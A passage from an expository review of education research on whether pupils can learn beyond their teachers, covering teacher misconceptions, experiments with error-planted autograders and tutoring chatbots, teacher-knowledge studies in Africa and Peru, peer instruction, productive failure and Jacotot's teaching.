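Students still made progress on these questions (gains of 0.31 and 0.37 SD), but how much depended on the student. Sadler and Sonnert included four reading and mathematics questions in the later tests, and students who got at least half of them right made moderate progress in science even where their teacher was wrong. The other students, about a quarter of the total, made no significant progress on a question unless their teacher knew the answer and there was no strong misconception. Sadler and Sonnert suggest that the stronger students learned from textbooks, homework or classmates, and that some of the others may not have tried very hard on a test that didn't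 count.

Chen and colleagues found that among students who answered a question correctly at the start of the year, about 20% got it wrong at the end if their teacher knew the answer, compared with about 30% if their teacher did not. Some students would get it wrong at the end with any teacher, because their first answers were lucky guesses. The teacher's mistake may account for the difference, about 10 in every 100 students who began with the right answer.

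Chen and colleagues suspect that these teachers held the misconception themselves and taught it with confidence. That would explain why the losses were greatest on questions with strong misconceptions. But a question that a biology teacher gets wrong may also be harder for students to remember correctly, whoever teaches it. Students whose teachers got a question wrong learned more slowly and lost more of what they knew, but those who began with a wrong answer still improved on average.

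### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers can better identify cause and effect by introducing errors themselves. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu et al., 2023) cites earlier experiments in which people learned simple matching tasks. Those who received inaccurate feedback were more likely to fail, whether the feedback came from a person or a computer. In one experiment, participants didn't start learning immediately when the feedback became accurate.

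More recently, Li, Song and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), they found that most learners struggled to detect the errors, although they could consult reading materials and the internet. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though every reply had a button for reporting problems and they could earn a small bonus by using it. They got 25 to 30% of the affected practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot had no planted errors got 60 to 66% of the same problems right.

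People had access to the chatbot while working on those problems, so some of the gap may come from copying wrong answers without believing them. Li and colleagues still concluded that undetected errors harmed both learning and people's confidence in their own ability.

The 2023 study is closer to the Oklahoma classes because it involved students' own mistakes. Students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois wrote short explanations of what pieces of code did. A computer marked each explanation right or wrong and always displayed model answers. The researchers secretly set it to mark some questions right and others wrong, whatever the student wrote. The students then explained slightly altered versions of the same code.

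In the online survey, students who had written a wrong answer recognised it as wrong an estimated 75% of the time if the computer marked it wrong, but only 20% of the time if the computer marked it right. This false approval also lowered their estimated chance of getting the altered question right from 37% to 16%. Students tended to skip the model answers once the computer had marked them right, and even those who read them often decided that their own answer was close enough. In interviews, where students had to explain their thinking, false approval lowered the chance of a correct answer by less, from 40% to 29%.

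The opposite error, marking a right answer wrong, lowered later scores in the survey but had no clear effect in the interviews. Li and colleagues think having to explain themselves may have protected the interviewed students. The final analysis included only 65 students, and the researchers could not choose who wrote a wrong answer. They adjusted for differences such as confidence and expected grade, but this is weaker than full random assignment.

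### When prior knowledge protects a learner

In the chatbot experiment, accuracy fell more for people who knew less about statistics. Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This works for someone whose beliefs are mostly right, but a beginner may not notice a conflict. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often, while non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience reported them less often.

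The programming students showed a different pattern. In the survey, those who expected an A noticed only about 18% of the times the computer approved their wrong answer, compared with 28% for students who expected lower grades. False approval reduced the stronger students' chance of a correct answer later from 45% to 19%, and the weaker students' chance from 24% to 11%. The stronger students' chance fell by more percentage points, but both groups lost a little over half of their chance of success.

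These results are compatible, because prior knowledge can help a learner notice an error only if the error conflicts with it. Someone who understands averages may see that a chatbot has calculated one incorrectly. But when a computer marks a student's mistake as correct, it reinforces what the student already thinks, and Li and colleagues suggest that stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers. A biology teacher who shares a student's misconception gives the same kind of false confirmation. This may be why shared misconceptions are hard to correct in class, and why it helps when a teacher knows which ones to look for.

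Students also tend to excuse the errors they do notice. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students thought less of a tutor who made a mistake, but they usually explained the mistake away or played it down. Their reactions did not differ consistently between tutors they believed to be human and those they believed to be AI. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students catch errors they can easily check, such as a reference that doesn't exist, but miss subtler ones in unfamiliar subjects. It cites a test in which medical trainees detected 55% of an AI's false statements, and 44.2% in complex cases.

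Warning learners that a chatbot may be wrong helps only somewhat. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested one chatbot that gave shorter replies and another that always expressed uncertainty. The shorter replies made logical errors easier to notice. Constant uncertainty made people less likely to adopt wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. When a chatbot sounds equally unsure about everything, learners can't use its tone to decide which replies to check.

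Planted errors may be more frequent or more serious than those a learner would normally meet. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that a language model wrote on a practice statistics exam, with the correct answers supplied by the instructors. It found errors in 6.99% of them, so a student who read 20 pieces would see one or two with errors on average. Many errors were only wrong words or bad translations, but others explained statistical concepts incorrectly. Errors were more common on some tasks than others, and 13 of the 38 tasks had none. An error that recurs on the same task can give a whole class the same misconception.

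In the British trial, human tutors checked every message from LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, before students saw it, and approved 74.4% without changes. Students who worked with the AI corrected their mistakes about as well as those with a human tutor, and did better on the next topic. The trial shows what an AI tutor can do when someone who knows the subject checks its work. In the planted-error experiments, the learners had to do that checking themselves.

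## Primary schools in Africa and Peru: pupils whose teachers know little of the subject

The American science teachers who took Sadler and Sonnert's test knew most of the right answers, but in many African primary schools, teachers struggle with material that their pupils are supposed to learn. If pupils cannot come to know more than their teachers, that limit should be easiest to see in these schools. Several surveys have tested both the pupils and their teachers.

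### What the pupils and teachers knew

SACMEQ, a group of education ministries in southern and eastern Africa, tests sixth-graders in mathematics and reading. *Africa's Skill Tragedy* (Bietenbeck, Piopiunik and Wiederhold, 2015) uses data from its 2000 and 2007 surveys on 74,708 pupils and 8,742 teachers in 13 countries. The teachers answered some of the pupils' questions and some harder ones. SACMEQ used the shared questions to put pupils and teachers on one scale, where 500 is the average pupil score in the 2000 survey and 100 points is one standard deviation.

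Only 30% of the sixth-graders chose the right formula for the number of pages left in a 130-page book after reading 78, compared with two-thirds of fourth-graders in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya 83% of teachers knew that "x/2 < 7" means x < 14, but in Lesotho only 43% did, slightly fewer than the 47% of American eighth-graders who had answered the same question correctly in another survey.

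Most teachers still scored far above their pupils. *Smarter Teachers, Smarter Pupils?* (Altinok, Antoninis and Nguyen-Van, 2017) reports teacher averages of about 750 in reading and 790 in mathematics. But a teacher can score high on a scale designed for sixth-graders without knowing the whole curriculum. South Africa's mathematics teachers averaged 764, yet *What do we know about primary teachers' mathematical content knowledge* (Venkat and Spaull, 2015), which matched the questions to the South African curriculum, found that 79% of sixth-grade mathematics teachers had knowledge below the level of grades six and seven.

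*The Lost Human Capital* (Bold, Filmer and colleagues, 2017) measured knowledge by school grade level. Its surveys tested more than 20,000 fourth-graders in Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Togo and Uganda. Interviewers tested the children one at a time, with instructions in their mother tongue, so that a child who couldn't read could still do the arithmetic. Teachers marked mock pupil tests, and the researchers used the marking to work out which grade of the curriculum each teacher had mastered.

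After three and a half years of school, the average pupil had mastered 1.5 grades. The average teacher had mastered 3.5 grades in language and 3.7 in mathematics, and just over a third of teachers had mastered no more than the second grade. Teachers had to answer every fourth-grade question correctly to be credited with the fourth grade. A more lenient rule raised their average to 4.5.

### Pupils who know more than their teacher

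None of these studies reports what share of pupils outscored their own teacher, which would be the most direct evidence against a cap. Researchers also disagree about whether pupils' and teachers' SACMEQ scores can be compared directly. Bietenbeck and colleagues and Spaull (2011), in *A Preliminary Analysis of SACMEQ III South Africa*, treat them as directly comparable, while Altinok and colleagues say that they are not.

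The published averages allow a rough guess at how many pupils know more than their teacher. Suppose that pupils' mathematics scores average 500 with an SD of 100, and teachers' scores average 790 with an SD of 105 (the spread Altinok and colleagues give). If both follow a bell curve and pupils are assigned to teachers at random, about 2% of pupils would outscore their teacher. The reading scores give almost the same answer. In the seven-country data, a little under a quarter of pupils had mastered at least three grades. With random assignment, roughly 8% of all pupils would be in this group and have a teacher who had mastered no more than two. The true share is probably lower, because good pupils tend to have good teachers and some pupils would have outscored their teacher only by luck.

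Otieno's Kenyan newspaper report, *Study shows some teachers weaker than their pupils*, describes tests of 211 teachers and 2,437 pupils in 72 primary schools. Teachers averaged 60% in mathematics and pupils 46%, and one teacher scored 17%. According to Inter Press Service, the researchers had expected teachers to score over 90%. The teachers' and pupils' scores may not be comparable, because Otieno writes that the teachers sat an exam like those for trainee teachers, and the pupils' questions may have been much easier.

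Venkat and Spaull describe other researchers' comparison of how South African pupils and teachers did on the 15 mathematics questions that both groups answered. Both groups did relatively badly on eight of the questions, and on another five the teachers did well and the pupils badly. The researchers had no category for questions on which pupils did well and teachers badly. This pattern would appear if teachers' knowledge capped what their pupils could learn, but it would also appear if some questions were harder than others for everyone.

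### Comparing a pupil's two subjects

Pupils with knowledgeable teachers tend to do better, but their teachers' knowledge may not be the reason. Ambitious parents might choose schools with good teachers and also help with homework. *The Impact of Teacher Subject Knowledge on Student Achievement* (Metzler and Woessmann, 2010) dealt with this by comparing each pupil's results in two subjects. It used a national survey of sixth-graders in Peru, which tested both pupils and teachers in mathematics and reading.

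In a simplified version of their model, a pupil's score in subject $j$ is

$$y_j = \beta T_j + a + u + \varepsilon_j.$$

Here $T_j$ is the teacher's knowledge of the subject, and $\beta$ is the effect we want to know. Everything about the pupil that helps equally in both subjects, such as general ability or a quiet place to study, goes into $a$. Everything about the teacher that does so, such as patience, goes into $u$. The last term, $\varepsilon_j$, covers whatever is left, including luck. If the same teacher teaches both subjects, subtracting the reading score from the mathematics score gives

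$$y_M - y_R = \beta\,(T_M - T_R) + (\varepsilon_M - \varepsilon_R).$$

Both $a$ and $u$ have disappeared, so the researchers don't need to measure them.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and luck plays no part. Rosa's teacher is one SD above average in mathematics and average in reading, while Luis's teacher is average in both. Both teachers explain well, which adds 0.2 SD to every score. Rosa's home and ability add another 0.8 SD, and Luis's subtract 0.5 SD.

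| | Mathematics | Reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Luis | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

If we compared only the pupils' mathematics scores, one SD of teacher knowledge would seem to raise scores by 1.4 SD. The correct figure is 0.1 SD, which we get from the difference between each pupil's own two scores.

Real pupils also have favourite subjects. This averages out over thousands of pupils unless pupils who are better at mathematics tend to get teachers who are also better at it. Metzler and Woessmann therefore concentrated on 4,302 pupils who had one teacher for both subjects and whose school had only one sixth-grade class, so nobody could have sorted them between classes. Most of these schools were in rural areas, where parents had little choice of school. Taking account of how much pupils liked each subject hardly changed the result.

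The method can't separate a teacher's knowledge of a subject from enthusiasm for it, since a teacher who knows more mathematics than reading may also enjoy teaching it more. The method also misses any benefit that spreads across subjects. If a teacher's better reading helps pupils understand word problems in mathematics, both scores rise and part of the gain cancels out.

### How much a teacher's knowledge adds

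All three research teams used versions of this comparison and found that pupils learned more from teachers who knew more. The table shows the effect of a one-SD increase in teacher knowledge on pupils' scores, before and after correcting for errors in the teacher tests.

| Study | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Metzler and Woessmann, Peru | 0.047 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Bietenbeck and colleagues, 13 African countries | 0.026 SD | 0.04 SD |
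| Bold and colleagues, seven African countries | 0.087 SD | 15–25% higher |

By the thresholds Kraft proposed for education programmes, the corrected effect in the 13 countries is small and the other two effects are medium. When Bietenbeck and colleagues compared different pupils in the same country, one SD of teacher knowledge went with 0.11 SD higher scores. This was about four times the 0.026 SD they found by comparing each pupil's scores in two subjects. About a third of the pupils had the same teacher for both subjects, and the within-pupil estimate for that group was almost the same, at 0.024 SD.

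The effects seem to come mostly from a single year with a teacher. In Peru, 39% of the pupils in the main sample had been with their teacher for only one year, and the effect for them was at least as large as the average. Bold and colleagues had tested each pupil's previous teacher as well as the current one, so they could estimate how much of the benefit remained a year later. It was about half (48.5%, with a plausible range of 39% to 72%).

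Better teachers in several successive years therefore add less than the sum of their separate effects. A teacher who has mastered one more grade adds about 0.061 of a grade to what a pupil knows after a year. If all the teachers in the first four years had mastered one more grade, the total would be about

$$0.061 \times (1 + 0.485 + 0.485^2 + 0.485^3) \approx 0.11$$

of a grade, or almost a month and a half of schooling.

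### Why errors in the tests matter so much

A teacher's test score depends partly on luck, such as which questions come up. This random error makes the effect of teachers' knowledge look smaller than it is, because some of the teachers who seem to know more don't. Subtracting a teacher's reading score from their mathematics score makes the problem worse, because it removes much of the real knowledge, which overlaps a lot between the two subjects, and keeps the random error from both tests.

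The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If mathematics and reading scores have reliabilities $\lambda_M$ and $\lambda_R$, equal spreads and a correlation of $r$, and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of the difference is

$$\lambda_\Delta = \frac{\lambda_M + \lambda_R - 2r}{2 - 2r}.$$

In Peru, the two tests had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.64, and teachers' scores on them had a correlation of 0.424. The difference between a teacher's two scores therefore had a reliability of 0.46, meaning that less than half of its variation was real. Metzler and Woessmann therefore divided their estimate by 0.46, which more than doubled it. They call the result an upper bound if a teacher's errors on the two tests are related, for instance because the teacher was ill on the day of the tests.

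Bietenbeck and colleagues calculated reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.75 for the SACMEQ tests. Altinok and colleagues looked at six countries separately and found values below 0.5 in most, including 0.33 in Swaziland. These results can both be right, because teachers within one country differ less in what they know than teachers across 13 countries, so luck accounts for a larger share of the variation in their scores.

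Measurement error in the teacher tests may explain why Altinok and colleagues found that, among pupils with one teacher for both subjects, teacher knowledge had no significant effect on mathematics in any of the six countries and affected reading only in Malawi. If each test had a reliability of 0.5 and teachers' scores on the two correlated at 0.34, as in the 13-country data, only 24% of the variation in the difference between a teacher's scores would be real. A true effect of 0.04 SD would then be estimated at about 0.01 SD, which is very hard to detect in a single country.

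Cheating could push the estimates in the other direction. Gustafsson and Nuga Deliwe (2018), in *Understanding patterns consistent with cheating in international test data*, point out that all the pupils in a SACMEQ survey sit the same test, which makes cheating easier. If a teacher whispers answers to the class, the teacher's knowledge will show up in the scores even if the pupils have learned nothing.

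### Absent teachers and missing textbooks

Teacher absence also limits what pupils can learn from their teachers. In unannounced visits to the schools in the seven-country study, teachers were missing from class 44% of the time. In about half of those cases, they were at school but not teaching. Fourth-graders were supposed to get 5 hours and 25 minutes of teaching a day but got 2 hours and 46 minutes.

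Bietenbeck and colleagues found that a teacher's knowledge mattered less when the teacher was often absent. Altinok and colleagues report a similar pattern in South Africa. Pupils whose teachers knew more scored higher if those teachers were rarely absent, but in some groups of frequently absent teachers, the pupils of those who knew more scored lower. Altinok and colleagues suggest that the best teachers may have been away most, but chance could also produce such results in small groups with unreliable tests.

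Teachers' knowledge should matter less where textbooks are available if pupils can learn from a book what their teacher doesn't know, and more if they need a teacher to make sense of the book. Over 40% of the pupils in the 13 countries had no textbook or shared one with at least two classmates. Before correction, one SD of teacher knowledge added 0.027 SD to pupils' scores where access to textbooks was average, but only 0.01 SD where access was one SD below average.

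The evidence therefore favours the second possibility. Bietenbeck and colleagues think it could help explain why, in an earlier experiment in Kenya, free textbooks did not improve the average pupil's results. The experimenters themselves said this was because most pupils couldn't read the books, which were in English.

But no one assigned textbooks at random in the SACMEQ surveys, and having more of them may partly be a sign of a school where children are in a better position to learn. Teacher knowledge also mattered more in schools with better facilities and in classes where the pupils' parents were more educated.

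### Why comparing countries gives a larger effect

Bietenbeck, Irmert and Sepahvand (2023), in *Teacher quality and cross-country differences in learning in francophone Sub-Saharan Africa*, found a much stronger relationship. They studied 62,934 sixth-graders in 14 mostly French-speaking countries, again comparing mathematics with reading. They could not see the scores of each pupil's own teacher, so they used the country average. A 1 SD increase in teacher knowledge was associated with 0.71 SD higher pupil scores, and differences in teacher knowledge accounted for 37% of the variation in average achievement between countries.

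In Burundi, for example, teachers scored 75 points higher in mathematics than in reading, and pupils scored 56 points higher. In Gabon, teachers scored 47 points lower in mathematics, and pupils scored 90 points lower. One exception is Madagascar, where teachers scored 78 points higher in mathematics but pupils scored only 9 points higher.

(In Gabon the average pupil scored 645 in reading and the average teacher 549, but this doesn't mean that the pupils read better. Pupils and teachers had separate scales, each set so that 500 was the average of its own group.)

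A country's average contains much less random error than one teacher's score, and it may better represent all the teachers a child has had over six years. Both would make the estimated effect larger than in the other studies. But there are only 14 countries, and anything else that favours one subject throughout a country could affect the result. Adjusting for textbooks and for the general population's literacy and numeracy changed the result little. Still, most teachers were once pupils in the same school system, so if a country's schools have long taught mathematics better than reading, its pupils and teachers will both be better at mathematics, even if teachers' knowledge makes little difference.

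The 13-country estimates suggest that teacher knowledge plays a far smaller role. Bietenbeck, Piopiunik and Wiederhold calculated that raising teachers' knowledge in every country to the level of the best country would increase pupils' scores by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

### Whether a teacher's knowledge is a cap

If pupils could never know more than their teacher, raising the teacher's knowledge by one grade would raise pupils already at that cap by one grade and leave the rest unchanged. The average gain, in grades, would equal the share of pupils who had reached the cap. Bold and colleagues' figure of 0.11 of a grade after four years would mean that about one pupil in nine had reached it. So even if there is a cap, it can't be what holds most pupils back. The average pupil was about two grades behind the average teacher.

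The evidence suggests that extra subject knowledge makes more difference among teachers who already know more. A cap on what pupils can learn would predict the opposite, since the pupils of the teachers who know least would reach it first. Altinok and colleagues compared teachers by how well they answered the questions they shared with pupils. Subject knowledge had a significant effect on reading in four of the six countries among the teachers who did best, but in only one among those who did worst. Venkat and Spaull cite a South African study of fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in which only those who answered all five questions on sixth-grade mathematics correctly had a positive effect on their pupils' results. They also cite a comparison of pupils' results in two subjects, which found an effect of teachers' knowledge only in the wealthiest fifth of South African schools.

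These results look more like a threshold than a cap. A teacher may need to know the basics well before knowing more helps pupils. The 13-country study found no sign of either, since the effect it measured was about the same size throughout. But it ranked teachers by how much better they were in one subject than in the other, so a teacher who was weak in both could appear in the middle.

Even a small effect of teacher knowledge can matter when teachers know far less than they should. The seven countries officially require teachers to have at least ten years of schooling, and 90% of teachers had completed it, but on average they had mastered only 3.5 grades' worth. Bold and colleagues estimate that if all teachers had mastered ten grades' worth, pupils would gain between 0.67 and 0.84 of a grade over their first four years. That would close about 30% of the gap between what pupils know and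 what the curriculum expects of them.

The estimate multiplies the gain from one extra grade by 6.5, which extrapolates far beyond the range of teachers' knowledge the researchers observed. About 90% of the teachers had mastered no more than five grades in language or six in mathematics, and the test stopped at the seventh grade. The gain would be smaller if knowledge beyond that level helps fourth-graders less, but it could be larger if knowledge starts to matter only once a teacher has mastered the basics.

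At the same rate, closing the whole gap through teacher knowledge alone would require teachers to master about 20 more grades, well beyond a university degree. In a later version of the paper, Bold, Filmer and colleagues (2019) estimate that pupils could be learning almost twice as much within 30 years if all new teachers had the required knowledge and teachers taught all their scheduled hours.

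## Classroom discussion when nobody in the group knows the answer

Pupils whose teacher doesn't know an answer can look for it in a book, if they have one and can read it. They may also be able to work it out with classmates who don't know it either. Many university lecturers use a similar method called peer instruction, which the physicist Eric Mazur developed. The lecturer asks the class a multiple-choice question without revealing the answer. Students vote alone, discuss the question with their neighbours and vote again.

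When students answer a question again after discussing it, more of them are usually right. They may have understood something during the discussion, or they may have copied a neighbour who seemed to know.

### A second question on the same concept

Michelle Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions*, tried to separate these explanations in a genetics course at the University of Colorado Boulder. About 350 students took part, according to Scheffer's *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al*. On 16 occasions, students voted on the answer to a question, discussed it and voted again. They then worked alone on a new question that had a different story but required the same concept. They had not yet been told the answer to the first question, so copying "B" from a neighbour would not have helped them with the new one.

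The class averaged 52% on the first vote, 68% after discussion and 73% on the new question. Of the students who began with a wrong answer, 42% switched to the right one, and 77% of those who switched got the new question right. Even among students who were wrong both times, 44% got the new question right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Inside Higher Ed quotes the researchers speculating that these students had begun to make sense of the concept but could not apply it until they saw a new question.

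Copying alone can't explain these results. But no comparison group answered the same questions without discussion, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from having longer to think. *Peer Instruction* (Porter, Bailey Lee and colleagues, 2011) cites physics research in which students did better on each successive question about a concept.

Porter and colleagues repeated the experiment in two computing courses, with 51 students in computer architecture and 45 in the theory of computation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, calculated from their results for each group of students.

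| Course | Before discussion | After discussion | New question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | 52% | 68% | 73% |
| Computer architecture | 50% | 73% | 65% |
| Theory of computation | 49% | 59% | about 50% |

Discussion raised scores on the question discussed in all three courses, but in the theory course little of the gain carried over to a new question. Of the theory students who switched from wrong to right after discussion, 53% got the new question right. Porter and colleagues argue that the new questions in computing were harder to answer with the same knowledge, because only 62% of the theory students who had been right both before and after discussion got them right, compared with 90% in genetics. Dividing 53% by 62% gives 85%, almost the same as the ratio in genetics (86%). This adjustment is reasonable, but the low scores could also mean that many students' understanding was fragile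 whether or not they had discussed the question.

### Groups in which everyone began wrong

Smith and colleagues also argued that some groups reached the right answer even though no member had started with it. University of Colorado Boulder's *CU-Boulder Researchers Show Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on 'Clicker' Questions* (2009) quotes Tin Tin Su, one of the researchers, calling this result unexpected and "dramatic".

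The argument is statistical. If a proportion $p$ of the class begins with the right answer and students form groups of $n$ at random, the proportion of groups in which nobody is right is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Nobody is right in only 11% of groups of three when 52% of students begin with the correct answer, but in 51% of groups when 20% do. In the second case, even if every group with a correct member adopted that member's answer, only 49% of the class would be right after the discussion. Any higher score must include students whose group had nobody to copy from. The evidence therefore comes from the difficult questions. *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning*, a 2011 follow-up by Smith and others, reports that scores on those questions rose markedly even for groups in which nobody had been right.

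Students don't sit at random, but this probably strengthens the argument. *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?* (Tullis and Goldstone, 2020) found that neighbours agreed more often than chance would predict, so more groups should have nobody right than the formula gives. Luck is a bigger problem, because a student who gives up one wrong answer and picks at random among the other three will be right a third of the time.

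In *Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts*, Versteeg, van Blankenstein and colleagues (2018) could observe such groups directly because they knew who had talked to whom. They studied 317 first-year medical students in Leiden, some of whom discussed their answers in random pairs while others reflected on theirs in silence. Both partners were right after discussion in 14% of cases when they had begun with the same wrong answer, and in 18% when they had begun with different wrong answers.

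So pairs can find the right answer even when neither student knows it at first. But among students who started with a wrong answer, only 19% of those whose partner was also wrong switched to the right one, compared with 22% of those who thought alone and 63% of those whose partner was right. Discussion had no measurable benefit when both students were wrong, and its advantage in this experiment came mostly from pairs in which one student already had the answer.

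### Copying the more confident partner

Students can gain more from discussing a question than from simply adopting the more confident partner's answer. Tullis and Goldstone studied 208 students, who rated their confidence before and after discussing 86 questions in psychology and education courses. Accuracy rose from 65% before discussion to 72% after. Confident students are more often right, but always adopting the more confident partner's answer would have raised accuracy to only 69%. When partners disagreed, the odds of keeping an answer were about 4.5 times higher for a student who was right than for an equally confident student who was wrong.

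Confidence still mattered, and students missed chances to learn from each other. If every pair with one right member had settled on the right answer, accuracy would have been 80%. Discussion can also entrench a shared misconception. Pairs who agreed at the start changed their answers less than 3% of the time, and they became about a point more confident on a ten-point scale even when both were wrong.

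How much students copy one another probably depends on how much a correct answer counts. *Instructional Interactions*, a teaching guide from CBE—Life Sciences Education, describes a course in which partners gave different answers 17% of the time when little depended on being right, but only 8% of the time when more did. Politeness can also keep students from correcting each other. In a small group described in the University of Georgia's *Correcting peers is key in small-group learning*, students never directly corrected one another, even when one of them knew that another was wrong.

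### How students can check reasons without knowing the answer

Students who don't know the answer to a problem may still be able to tell that an argument for a particular answer is bad. Suppose two healthy parents each carry one copy of a faulty gene, and a child becomes ill only by inheriting both faulty copies. They have a healthy daughter. What is the chance that she is a carrier?

Ana says the chance that the daughter is a carrier is 1/2, because two of the four equally likely combinations make a child a carrier. Ben says 1/3. Because the daughter is healthy, he rules out the combination with two faulty copies, but he thinks only one of the remaining three makes her a carrier. Ana learns from Ben that she counted a combination that can't have occurred. Ben sees from Ana's count that the faulty copy could come from either parent, so two of the three combinations make the daughter a carrier.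 Together they reach 2/3, which neither had proposed.

Ana and Ben can do this because they made different mistakes and each accepts the fact the other points out. No one has to confirm that the conclusion is right, and people who propose having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge hope for the same thing. If Ana and Ben had both forgotten that the daughter was healthy, they would have given consistent reasons for a wrong answer. The method also doesn't work for conventions, such as the ASL handshape for vehicles.

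A student can do some of this checking alone. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues observed that students who learned more from worked physics examples spent more time explaining the steps to themselves, and more often noticed when they hadn't understood something. Explaining might have been a habit of good students rather than a cause of their learning, so in 1994 Chi and colleagues prompted 14 eighth-graders to explain each line of a text about blood circulation. These students learned more than ten others who read the text twice instead.

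That experiment was small, and the text was correct. Explaining helped students work out what the text implied or notice where it contradicted their own picture of the heart, but it gave them no new facts about blood. The silent students in Leiden were also explaining to themselves, with a summary sheet on the concepts in front of them, which may be why they did as well as students with a partner who was wrong.

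### Struggling first and being taught afterwards

In productive failure, a method that Manu Kapur developed, students try to solve a problem before anyone has taught them how, usually fail, and then have the lesson. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, describe an experiment with 133 ninth-graders in Singapore. The students received the number of goals that three footballers had scored in each of 20 seasons, and had to invent a formula showing who was the most consistent. The standard answer is the standard deviation,

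$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the number of goals in season $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the player's average and $N$ is the number of seasons.

Neither the average nor the range separates the three players, because each averages 14 goals a season, with a best season of 19 and a worst of 9. A student might try the average change from one season to the next. This correctly identifies Dave Backhand as the most consistent, at 2.8 goals, but it makes Mike Arwen (4.4) look almost as erratic as Ivan Right (4.8). Arwen's standard deviation is 2.6, much closer to Backhand's 2.4 than to Right's 3.4, because his scores go up and down nearly every year without straying far from 14. When the teacher explains the formula for standard deviation, a student who has tried averaging the changes has a reason to care that the formula ignores the order of the seasons.

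Groups came up with six solutions on average, but none found the standard deviation or any other formula that worked consistently. The teacher then compared their attempts and taught the standard method. Other classes had the lesson first and worked on the football problem afterwards. On a test the next day, the students who had tried the problem first understood the concept better and were better at adapting it to new problems, but no better at the calculation. The same teacher taught everyone, but each class used only one of the two methods, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

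Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried to solve a problem before being taught did better on conceptual understanding and transfer than students who were taught first. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations on average, and up to 0.58 in studies that followed the method closely. In grades two to five, children did better when they were taught first. An effect of 0.36 is large by Kraft's thresholds, though tests designed by the researchers themselves tend to inflate effects.

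In all of these studies, students struggled with problems before they were taught how to solve them. In an interview with Terada, Kapur said that failure can make students want to learn and help them see what they lack, but that a teacher or expert must then explain the problem and its solution. Struggling first helped the Singapore students learn more from their teacher's explanation, but they did not discover what the teacher knew on their own.

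The 2011 genetics study supports the same conclusion. Discussion alone and the lecturer's explanation alone produced similar gains on the new question, but discussion followed by an explanation produced much larger ones. The combination also took longer. In the course for biology majors, it took almost five minutes, compared with about three for discussion alone and two for explanation alone.

### The case against discovery

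*Putting Students on the Path to Learning*, by Clark, Kirschner and Sweller, summarizes their 2006 critique of teaching with little guidance, the best-known critique of its kind. They argued that people can keep only a few new things in mind at once, so a beginner who is searching for a solution has little capacity left for learning the method and would learn it better from a worked example. They said that half a century of experiments supported this, and that guidance loses its advantage only once learners know enough to guide themselves. Critics replied that good problem-based courses do provide guidance. Sweller, Kirschner and Clark answered that making a learner discover a solution always provides less guidance than presenting it.

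Richard Mayer had reached a similar conclusion in 2004. He reviewed research from the 1960s on problem-solving rules, from the 1970s on children's understanding of conservation of quantity, and from the 1980s on the programming language Logo. In each decade, students who explored freely learned less than students whose teachers guided their exploration.

Louis Alfieri and colleagues quantified this distinction in 2011. In 580 comparisons, students who had to discover things unaided did worse than those taught explicitly, by 0.38 SD. In another 360 comparisons, students who had support while discovering things, such as feedback or prompts to explain, did better than those taught in other ways, by 0.30 SD. The two sides therefore disagree more about when students should get guidance than about whether they need it.

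Experiments on timing have given mixed results. He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025), in *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?*, taught the same biochemistry topic to two groups of undergraduates. Among 367 introductory biology students, those who started with problems did better on questions similar to the ones they had practised. Among 138 biochemistry students, who knew more, those who started with instruction did better. The theory behind the 2006 paper would suggest the reverse, since beginners should need instruction first. The results don't fit productive failure either, which predicts that starting with problems should help both groups. The order made no significant difference to either group on less familiar problems.

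### Jacotot, who taught without explaining

The idea that teachers can teach what they don't know is much older than these experiments. In 1818 Joseph Jacotot, a French exile, was lecturing at Louvain, in what is now Belgium. Many of his students knew no French, and he knew no Flemish. He had them buy a bilingual edition of Fénelon's novel *Télémaque* and told them, through an interpreter, to learn the French text using the translation, repeat it until they knew it, and then write in French what they thought of it. Their essays were much better than he expected. Jacotot concluded that students don't need explanations and that a teacher doesn't need to know the subject. The philosopher Jacques Rancière revived the story in *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1987), which argues that all people are equally intelligent and that a teacher who explains everything teaches students to depend on explanations.

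Jacotot knew French, which his students were learning, but had no language in which to explain it to them. Fénelon and the translator supplied the knowledge, while Jacotot chose the book, set the tasks and insisted that students pay attention and justify what they wrote by pointing to the text. He could also read their essays and judge whether the French was good.

Jacotot's later lessons in painting and the piano, neither of which he could do well, fit the claim better. A teacher who can't play can still make a pupil practise, ask what the pupil notices and demand reasons. In Rancière's account, such a teacher checks whether the student has really searched, not whether the student has found the right thing. A pupil who misreads a rhythm the same way every time could pass that check.

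The historical evidence is weak. It comes largely from Jacotot and his supporters, and there was no comparison group or independent test of what the students knew before and after. The students were at university and had chosen to attend his lectures, and some may have known more French than he realized, because France had ruled the region until 1814.

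## Apprentices and masters in science, music and crafts

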